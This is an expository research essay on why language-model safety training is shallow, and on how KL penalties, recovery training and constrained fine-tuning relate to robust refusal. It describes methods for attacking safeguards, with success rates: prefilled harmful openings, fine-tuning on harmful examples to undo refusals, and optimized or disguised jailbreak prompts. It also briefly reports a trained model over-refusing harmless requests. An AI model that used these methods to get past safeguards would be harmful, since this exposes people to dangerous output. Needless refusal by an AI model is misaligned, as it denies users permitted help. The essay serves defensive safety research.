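# Does Deep Safety Training Require a Language Model to Move Far from Its Pretrained Distribution?

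## The dispute and the background it needs

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to write from a very large body of text. Safety training usually rewards good answers and penalizes statistical distance between the new model and an earlier version of it. The resulting safety is often easy to undo. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. The share of test requests that drew harmful output rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient steps (small updates to the model's weights).

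These two facts may be connected. The safety may be fragile because the penalty kept the model too close to where it started. If robust safety requires a large move away from the pretrained model, the penalty hinders it, and developers who want robustness should weaken or drop the penalty. Otherwise, they can keep the penalty, and the fragility has another cause.

The strength of the penalty makes a practical difference. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports results for a safety-training method at several penalty strengths. With the weakest penalty, the model withstood 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and 3.7 on HumanEval, a coding test. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, it withstood only 93.6%. An intermediate strength gave 98.3% and the best general scores. Results like this lead people to ask how far a model has to move to be safe. But one sweep on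 one method settles little, and this one varied the strength of the penalty without showing how much movement safety requires.

### From next-token prediction to refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

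$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it. To produce text, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. So for every prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses. The "pretrained distribution" is the one it defines at the end of pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in real text.

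That stage produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to refuse requests. Qi and colleagues gave two base models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output on 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B on 85.4%. For the chat versions, the rates were 0% and 2.1%, respectively.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of how developers turn a pretrained model into one that follows instructions. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is still next-token prediction, but on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses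 to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, higher for responses that people prefer. Finally, the SFT model generated answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the weights toward answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular alternative that pursues the same objective by training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

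None of this is specific to safety. OpenAI's labelers prioritized helpfulness when they ranked training data, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. As *Suan* (2026) points out, people can prefer a response with harmful content, so some developers add a second model that scores harm and train the language model on both scores.

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat how to break into someone's house, it began "I cannot fulfill your request." It opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful instructions. They attribute much of safety training's fragility to the fact that it mostly changes these first few tokens.

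### KL divergence

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

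Suppose a harmful prompt has only two possible responses, refuse and comply. An earlier model refuses 20% of the time and the newly trained one 90% of the time. The divergence of the new model from the earlier one is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15 nats. Swapping the two models gives 1.36 nats, so the order matters, and RLHF puts the new model first. A new model that always refused would have a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, from the earlier one. If the earlier model never refused, the divergence would be infinite if the new one ever did.

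### The objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen earlier model. The KL penalty measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation. At each token, the software subtracts $\beta$ times the difference between the trained model's and the reference model's log-probabilities for that token. It adds the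 reward model's score once, at the end of the response.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which made early use of the penalty on language models, gives several reasons for it. The penalty keeps the responses varied, and it keeps the model in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ouyang and colleagues give the second reason in the form now commonly used, as a guard against reward overoptimization, which means raising the score of an imperfect reward model past the point where real quality starts to fall.

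The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work and build on:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this by showing that, for any single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence cannot be negative, so the objective reaches its maximum exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

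In the earlier two-response example, if the reference model refuses 20% of the time and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, the optimal model refuses about 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 65% at 0.5, and 93% at 0.25. Whatever $\beta$ is, two responses with equal reward keep the same relative odds they had in the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and the optimal model as the updated belief.

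The formula also shows how much the optimum depends on the reference model. If the reference refused one time in a million, the optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ would still refuse only about once in 18,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the reference gives a response zero probability, no reward can make the optimum produce it.

In practice, training may not reach the optimum. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which a basic reinforcement learning algorithm needs exponentially many steps to get close to the best reward, even when it starts from a good base model. This holds with or without the KL penalty.

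### Which earlier model?

The penalty keeps the model near its reference, but not necessarily near its pretrained distribution, because the reference is often not the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained GPT-2 as the reference for their summarization models, but for the style tasks they used a GPT-2 they had first fine-tuned on books. Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference for InstructGPT. According to Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, the reference in RLHF is almost always the initial SFT model, and in practice developers also often use a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. Theoretical papers, including Huang and colleagues', tend to define the penalty relative to the base model.

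The final model can be much further from the pretrained model than from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Suppose the pretrained model refuses the harmful prompt 20% of the time, SFT raises that to 70%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. The final model is then 1.15 nats from the pretrained model but only 0.12 nats from the SFT model, and the KL penalty uses the smaller figure. Most of the distance from pretraining came during SFT, when no KL penalty applied. InstructGPT's training also included a separate term that kept the model closer to pretraining by rewarding high probability on pretraining text. OpenAI added it to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

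Not every developer keeps the reference fixed. Huang and colleagues cite recipes, including DeepSeek's, that periodically reset the reference to the latest version of the model in training, so small permitted steps can add up to a large move from the starting point. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model of that name, omits the KL term from its reinforcement learning stage, calls this common practice, and reports no resulting overoptimization or instability.

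So the question can be whether robust safety requires moving far from the pretrained distribution, or whether it requires moving far from the reference model. The standard penalty would directly discourage robust safety only if it requires moving far from the reference model.

### Three positions

One position is that deep refusal is cheap. A model that can turn back to a refusal even partway through a harmful answer differs from its reference only in contexts that rarely occur, so the divergence averaged over everything people ask stays small. The mathematics for this comes from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, who prove that the always-safe distribution closest to the reference is the reference restricted to its own safe responses, at a cost fixed by how often the reference already responds safely. (They needed the result for choosing training data, and make no claim about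 depth.)

Young (2026) takes the opposing position in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*: "Deeper alignment requires more total KL divergence from the base model."

A third position is that robustness depends on what training changes inside the network. On this view, output distance is the wrong thing to measure, because similar outputs neither guarantee that change nor rule it out. The central experiment is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), where models trained to give nearly the same outputs relearned a removed skill at very different speeds.

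The claim that deep refusal requires little divergence from the base model and the claim that greater depth requires more divergence can both be true. Young's analysis holds a single prompt fixed and offers no rule for combining prompts, while the first claim is about an average over all prompts. Divergence can be high on harmful prompts and still be low on average. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a safety-trained model whose divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety data and is very low on general data. The two claims conflict only if someone extends Young's to the average over all prompts and holds that the increase in that average is large enough for an ordinary penalty on divergence to prevent.

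The claim about internal change is compatible with a model learning to turn back from a harmful answer with little KL divergence, because its resistance to further fine-tuning could depend on something that KL divergence doesn't measure. The claim is also compatible with Young's, at least as Young frames it, since Young's analysis excludes methods that act on a model's internal activations. But it conflicts with using the size of a model's KL divergence to infer how well its safety will survive further training, which people on either side might want to do.

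## What it means for safety training to be deep

Researchers use "deep" for at least three properties of a safety-trained model, which may require different amounts of movement away from the pretrained distribution.

Token depth is how far into a harmful answer a model will still switch to a refusal. To measure it, a researcher supplies the opening of a harmful answer as though the model had written it, lets the model continue, and checks whether the rest is harmful. Durability is how well safe behaviour survives further fine-tuning. To test it, a researcher fine-tunes the model on harmful or ordinary examples and repeats the safety evaluation. Depth can also mean change in the model's internal representations, the patterns of activations it computes between input and output. At the extreme, training removes a capability, so that the model could not give a competent harmful answer even if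 it complied. Qi and colleagues, who introduced the contrast between shallow and deep safety alignment, deal mainly with token depth, but they note that depth "may be multi-dimensional" and that staying safe after fine-tuning is another form of it.

Token depth is directly connected to KL divergence. Suppose a pretrained model would continue a harmful answer after 50 tokens and the safety-trained model would refuse. Their output distributions must then differ at that point, and the only open question is how much this difference adds to an average over everything people ask. The definition of durability implies no such connection, because durability depends on how the output probabilities would change under future training. Internal change is even less closely tied to KL divergence, since outputs can change while almost everything inside the network stays the same.

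### Safety in the first few tokens

In a paper released in June 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when training has changed the base model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a refusal.

Their simplest experiment involves no training. They gave the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B the same 330 harmful instructions again, but forced each response to begin with a few words of refusal. Llama's rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot", to 5.4% with "I cannot fulfill", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0% with the longest of these openings. Pretraining data contains many refusals, and text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. So a developer can get nearly all the safety that ordinary tests measure by making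 the model more likely to produce those opening words.

To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of the two models with their base versions, token by token. They paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer, which they had generated with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo stripped of its safety training. At each position $k$ in the harmful answer $y$ they computed

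$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This is the divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, given the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. For both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later, when the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training. The chat models' behaviour matched this pattern, with their rate of harmful output rising from near zero to above 50% as Qi and colleagues supplied more of the harmful answer.

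They suggest, plausibly, that the pattern arises because neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning gives the model practice at recovering from a harmful opening. People who write demonstrations for fine-tuning don't write answers that start out harmful and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening for the reward model to score.

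A limiting case makes the problem plain. Let $h$ be a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token. The probability of the whole answer is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training could set the first factor to zero and leave the second at one. The model would then never produce the harmful answer by itself, but would always complete it if someone supplied a single token. It would appear perfectly safe in an evaluation that only samples the model's own responses.

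### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues then tried to build the opposite. They collected 256 triplets, each consisting of a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. From these they made what they call safety recovery examples, in which the response opens with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and then switches abruptly to the refusal. The result isn't coherent English, which is why such text rarely turns up in ordinary training data. To keep the model's general behaviour steady, they mixed in harmless instructions from a public dataset, with answers that the original chat model had written. Starting from Llama-2-7B-Chat, they minimized

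$$\alpha\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the harmless instructions and answers and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random length between 1 and 100 tokens.

Retraining had a large effect on token depth. When Qi and colleagues supplied harmful openings of 5 to 40 tokens, the original chat model went on to produce harmful output in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained model in about 3% to 5%. Retraining also made some other attacks less effective. An attack that appends automatically optimized text to the request succeeded on 65.6% of a standard set of harmful requests before retraining and 19.0% after. The success rate of an attack that disguises the request as a coding task fell less, from 82.5% to 53.5%.

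Divergence from the base model also rose at the later tokens of harmful answers, where it had been low. Qi and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because KL divergence would also have risen if the model had become more harmful at those positions. The evidence that the change made the model safer comes from the attack results.

The model's general performance changed little. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tests each rose or fell by 1.3 points or less. The deeper refusal came from training an existing chat model on a few hundred examples, so this is decent evidence that a small model can gain token depth without much damage elsewhere. Qi and colleagues could not repeat all of Llama's safety training with recovery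 examples included, and they consider their version, which adds the examples afterward, suboptimal.

How far into a response the model could still refuse depended on the length of the harmful openings in its training examples. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model produced harmful output after harmful openings of different lengths. Each row is a version of the model trained on examples with harmful openings up to a given length.

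| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 tokens supplied | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

A model trained only with openings of up to five tokens was not much better than the original at 40 tokens. The version trained with up to 100 still held up fairly well at 160, so the training generalizes somewhat, but the model does not seem to have learned a rule like "stop whenever the answer is harmful". The AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly with each increase in training depth, from 50.9% at 5 tokens to 49.5% at 100.

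Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, tried to work out in theory how deep the training should go. They treat a language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here a state is the text so far, and each new token moves the model to another state. Some states are harmful and some are refusals. Kao and colleagues represent fine-tuning as a series of shrinking nudges to the table of transition probabilities:

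$$Q_T = Q_0 + \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t B$$

$Q_0$ is the original table, $B$ pushes probability towards staying in a refusal, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes each nudge smaller than the last. Their theorem states that if $\alpha$ is large enough and

$$T > \frac{\ln\big(\delta(1-\gamma)\big)}{\ln \gamma} - 1$$

then the chance of leaving a refusal state falls to $\delta$ or less. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that takes 65 steps. They also argue that developers can trade depth for width, because an ensemble of several models can meet a safety target with less training of each.

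The theory gives little help in deciding how deep to train. The required number of steps doesn't depend on the position of the refusal, so the theorem gives no reason why switching to refusal at token 100 should be harder than at token 5. It also relies on the assumption that once a model begins to refuse, it never goes back to harmful text. In Kao and colleagues' worked example, the formula gives an impossible probability of about 1.5 for staying in the refusal state, which they fix by rescaling the table. Distance from the base model does not enter into the result. The most useful idea is probably that of refusal as a state that a deeply trained model can enter from anywhere and does not leave.

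### Where the change sits in newer models

Qi and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 on Llama-2 and the first Gemma, which are small, old models. Work from 2025 and 2026 finds much the same weakness in later models, with some complications.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, supplied harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens to models from several developers. With 25 tokens supplied, refusal rates that had been near 100% dropped below 10%, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did better but still fell below 25% at 100 tokens. They also tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues devised. At 500 tokens it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of harmful requests, while the ordinary Gemma refused about 1% of the time or less. So recovery training was a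 real improvement, and it wore off with depth. (These figures count a refusal only if a recognizable phrase such as "I cannot" appears within the next 50 tokens, so they may miss a model that drifts into harmless text.)

The uneven pattern of KL divergence persists too. For Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a divergence between the aligned and base models of about 1.8 per token at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones. But there are many more late tokens than early ones. Five tokens at 1.8 add up to 9, while a hundred at 0.5 add up to 50. Qi and colleagues wrote that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens. On Bach and colleagues' figures, the first few tokens would have the highest divergence per token, but most of the total over a long response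 would come from later tokens.

Much of the later divergence may have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues looked for tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most of the frequent ones were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, not harmful content. They then changed how each token is chosen, penalizing the ones the base model favoured. Harmful output after short harmful openings fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and the divergence from the base model rose to about 10 per token early on and 6 later. Greater token depth therefore came with a far larger divergence in this case. But the method pushes the model away from all the base model's preferences, whether or not they concern safety, so a large divergence was bound to follow. The result doesn't show how much divergence was necessary for the safety gain.

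Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, put the idea of shallowness into a formal definition. Safety alignment is shallow if there are positions $t_1$ and $t_2$, with $t_2 \ge t_1$, such that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{data}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{aligned}}\big) < \varepsilon_1 \;\text{ for } t < t_1, \qquad \big\| p_{\mathrm{aligned}} - p_{\mathrm{base}} \big\| < \varepsilon_2 \;\text{ for } t > t_2$$

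Each $p$ is a distribution over the next token after the first $t$ tokens of a response, and $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution in the safety-training data. Alignment is shallow if the aligned model matches that data early in the response and matches the base model late in the response. The definition doesn't fix $t_2$, so shallowness is a matter of degree. The second condition makes closeness to the base model part of what "shallow" means, so by this definition a model that is deep on harmful answers has to differ from its base model at late positions.

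Lyu and colleagues also investigated why a few tokens matter so much. Using the 256 triplets from Qi and colleagues, they recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each successive token of a refusal and of a harmful answer. In both cases, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, to around 0.5. The base model already continues either kind of answer with some confidence once it has begun, so training has little to correct at later tokens. The same tendency also works against refusals, as Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage can make a model stop refusing even after many tokens of refusal. Token depth, counted from the start of the response, therefore doesn't capture the ability to return to a refusal from any point, which a robust model would also need.

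The first few tokens matter because most chat models in effect decide there whether to comply. If the decision comes later, the change made by training can come later too. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. Using per-token KL, they found that the effect of training was concentrated in this deliberation. The share of safe responses to attacks spread over several conversational turns rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over five benchmarks. The trained model also refused more harmless requests, 20.4% against 10.0% on one test. So a change confined to a short span can protect well against at least one family of attacks. Qi and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it would protect against someone who can write the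 start of the model's response, including the decision. Other training, as in *SAVeR$^2$*, spreads the change over the whole response.

### Token depth without durability

Qi and colleagues' retrained model also shows that token depth doesn't guarantee durability. It had resisted nearly every harmful opening, but after they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, it produced harmful output on 55.2% of plain harmful requests. The recovery training still helped, since the original chat model reached 88.9% after fine-tuning on the same examples.

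The retrained model held up much better against ordinary fine-tuning. Training the original chat model to summarize dialogues raised its rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 23.4%, though nothing in the data was harmful. After the same training, the retrained model's rate was 2.1%. Durability therefore depends on what the later training contains, so a single figure for it can mislead.

When Qi and colleagues tracked the original model during harmful fine-tuning, they found the largest errors, gradients and shifts in output at the start of the response. They therefore designed a fine-tuning objective to protect the first tokens. It penalises departures from the already aligned model, strongly for the first five tokens and only slightly for later ones. Under this objective, the same 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful output only to 4.6%, while performance on ordinary tasks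 improved almost as much as under standard fine-tuning. A weak penalty at every position gave no real protection, with harmful output reaching 86.2%. A strong penalty at every position kept the model safe but stopped it from learning the new task. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems ended at 2.1%, compared with 41.7% under standard fine-tuning.

The constrained objective protects the model's safety without giving it any token depth. It starts from the same shallow chat model, at the same distance from its base model, and protects it by keeping it close to a reference during later training. This works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses the objective. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose it on customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it, and most people who ask for durable safety want it to hold in that second case.

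### Refusal and internal change

A model can also learn to refuse with no change to its internal representations. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much of alignment is superficial in this sense. A language model's last step is a linear layer that turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything below that layer in the base versions of Llama-2 and trained only an adjustment to the layer, so that the outputs would imitate those of the chat model. For any given text, the activations below the output layer stayed the same as the base model's.

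That was enough to cut the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 66% to zero for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to zero for the 13-billion-parameter one, the same as for the official chat versions. Other parts of alignment transferred less completely. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller base model scored 3.7%, the adjusted one 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. On a test of truthfulness, the adjusted 7-billion model nearly matched the chat model, but the 13-billion one fell well short.

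The results by token position fit what Qi and colleagues found. Over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where the base and chat models differ most, the adjusted output layer brought the divergence from the chat model almost to zero. At later positions a gap remained. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper knowledge, involving reasoning and the integration of context. In their main example, the adjusted model lays out a solution to an arithmetic problem in the chat model's style but gets the answer wrong. The gap therefore shows that alignment training changes something at later positions that a simple output layer can't reproduce, but it doesn't show that the change concerns safety. The AdvBench test also didn't supply harmful openings, so it is unclear whether an output layer alone could teach a model to switch to refusing after one. That would seem to require recognizing,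 partway through a response, that the text so far is harmful.

Many models appear to represent internally that the answer they are writing is harmful, which is the information token depth requires, but they do not use it during ordinary generation. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response, then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at those tokens to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. The classifier was right more than 99.5% of the time across several model families, including models that would have continued the harmful answer. In many models, inserting the markers also brought back refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time with the markers inserted, even 500 tokens into a harmful answer.

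Zhang and colleagues attribute the signal to safety training, which has taught models to refuse right after those markers. That may be part of the explanation, but the classifier worked almost as well on a DeepSeek model that seldom refused, and a network could learn to represent harmful subject matter from pretraining alone. If so, these models lack a link from the representation to the output. Adding that link would change the output distribution on harmful answers, perhaps sharply, with little change to the representations.

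Losing a capability is a stronger kind of internal change, and refusal training doesn't seem to cause it. The six gradient steps that undid Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals could hardly have taught it the content of harmful answers, so it must have kept that knowledge from pretraining. Researchers test whether a capability is really gone by measuring how fast it returns under retraining.

A model can also lack a capability and never refuse anything. If a developer removed all chemistry from the pretraining text, the resulting model might attempt any request for a dangerous synthesis and get it wrong. It would have no token depth, but it would still be hard to make dangerous because someone would have to teach it the chemistry first. Its KL divergence from its pretrained distribution would be zero, since no safety training took place.

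## What a KL divergence counts and what it leaves out

Whether a model has moved "far" from its pretrained distribution depends on which contexts the average covers, which of the two models comes first in the formula, and which earlier model serves as the reference. The choice of contexts alone can change the answer greatly. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tuned language models on a game in which the model must never reveal a password. They trained one version directly to lower the risk of a leak, and another to make its worst failures easier to forecast. At the first generated token, the risk-trained version was 0.95 nats from the original model and the forecast-trained version was 0.0064, about 149 times less. At the first token of a reply with the model's thinking mode switched off, the risk-trained version was at 2.44 nats and the forecast-trained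 version at 1.35, less than a twofold difference.

### Prefixes count only as often as the model reaches them

The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio of two models' probabilities for a response is a sum over its tokens. Averaging that sum over responses drawn from the trained model gives the chain rule for KL divergence, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, set out for language models. It can be written as

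$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_{s} \pi(s \mid x)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, s) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

Here $s$ runs over every possible unfinished response, or prefix, including the empty one, and $\pi(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model's response begins with $s$. The divergence on the right is between the two models' predictions for the next token after $s$. Each prefix contributes this divergence multiplied by how often the trained model produces that prefix. Aggregate KL also weights each prompt by its frequency in the stated distribution.

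The reference model refuses the earlier prompt 20% of the time. Suppose that once it has begun a harmful answer, it abandons it 1% of the time, and that training raises this to 95%. The divergence at that point is about 4.2 nats, a drastic change. If the trained model still begins a harmful answer 10% of the time, the change adds 0.42 nats to the divergence on this prompt, on top of 1.15 nats for the opening choice. If it begins one 0.1% of the time, the change adds 0.004 nats. If it never begins one, the change adds nothing, and neither would the opposite change, which would make the model complete every harmful answer that someone else began.

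The usual KL penalty neither blocks nor rewards a change at a prefix the trained model never reaches, and the reward model has nothing to score there either. The model's behavior at such a prefix depends on the reference model's behavior and on side effects of training elsewhere, since all contexts share the same weights. It is therefore hard to attribute shallow refusal to the penalty in a model that already opens with a refusal every time. Early in training, however, the model still produces harmful openings, and the penalty does count changes after them.

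If the developer supplies the harmful opening during training and lets the model continue, the opening is part of the context. The divergence after it is then no longer multiplied by the probability that the model would write the opening itself, so the penalty includes the full 4.2 nats. A KL penalty can therefore have almost no effect on deep refusal or seriously hinder it, depending on where the training responses start.

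The per-token curves that Qi and colleagues measured follow harmful answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat hardly ever produces on its own. By the chain rule, the chat model's own sequence-level divergence therefore gives full weight to the first position of those answers and almost none to the later positions. The curves show where the two models differ, but not how much of a penalty each position would have incurred. Similarly, the sum of Bach and colleagues' per-token figures is a sequence-level divergence only along text that the aligned model generates itself.

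Estimates of the divergence can also easily miss rarely reached prefixes. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so the standard method samples some from the trained model and averages the log-ratio. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) show in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can even be negative. They reduce the noise by computing the exact next-token divergence at each sampled prefix. But a prefix reached once in a million responses will almost certainly still be absent from a sample of a few thousand.

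Many training logs report the average divergence per token, which can make a large change look small. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a model to play a teacher, rewarding it for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. They capped its divergence from the base model, Mixtral, over the whole conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the model used much of the allowed divergence early to switch to saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a safe, middling reward. Once the silence began, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. In longer conversations, where the same cap meant less divergence per token, the teacher was silent about as often or more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence. Most of the divergence in a refusal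 similarly comes from the opening words, after which the reference model would mostly continue refusing anyway.

### Removing a behaviour and adding one

The standard penalty puts the trained model first, and in that order the divergence stays finite when a behaviour is removed. In the earlier example, where the reference complies 80% of the time, eliminating compliance gives a divergence of 1.61 nats. With the reference first, the formula averages over the reference's responses, 80% of which the trained model now rarely produces. The divergence is then 5.0 nats if compliance falls to one in a thousand, 10.6 if it falls to one in a million, and infinite if it falls to zero.

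Adding a behaviour reverses the comparison. Suppose the reference refuses once in a million times and the trained model refuses 90% of the time. The divergence is 12.1 nats with the trained model first and 2.3 with the reference first. (Language models normally give every token some probability, so the infinities are limits that real models only approach.) Cohen and colleagues see the main attraction of putting the trained model first as a guarantee that a model at finite divergence from the reference will never do something the reference would never do. This standard direction therefore gives a small divergence for suppressing what the reference does and a large one for introducing what it doesn't do. Refusing at the start of a response is mostly suppression, because even base models refuse some harmful requests. Turning back in the middle of a harmful answer may be closer to introducing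 something new.

Some training software doesn't apply the direction that its developers write down. Many implementations estimate the divergence with a formula known as k3, which for a sampled output $y$ is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

The average of k3 is the correct divergence, with the trained model first. But Tang and Munos prove that using k3 as a loss and differentiating it produces updates that reduce the divergence with the reference first. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another, uses k3 this way. For whole sequences, the next-token divergences then have the reference first, but the prefixes still come from the trained model, so prefixes it doesn't reach still don't count.

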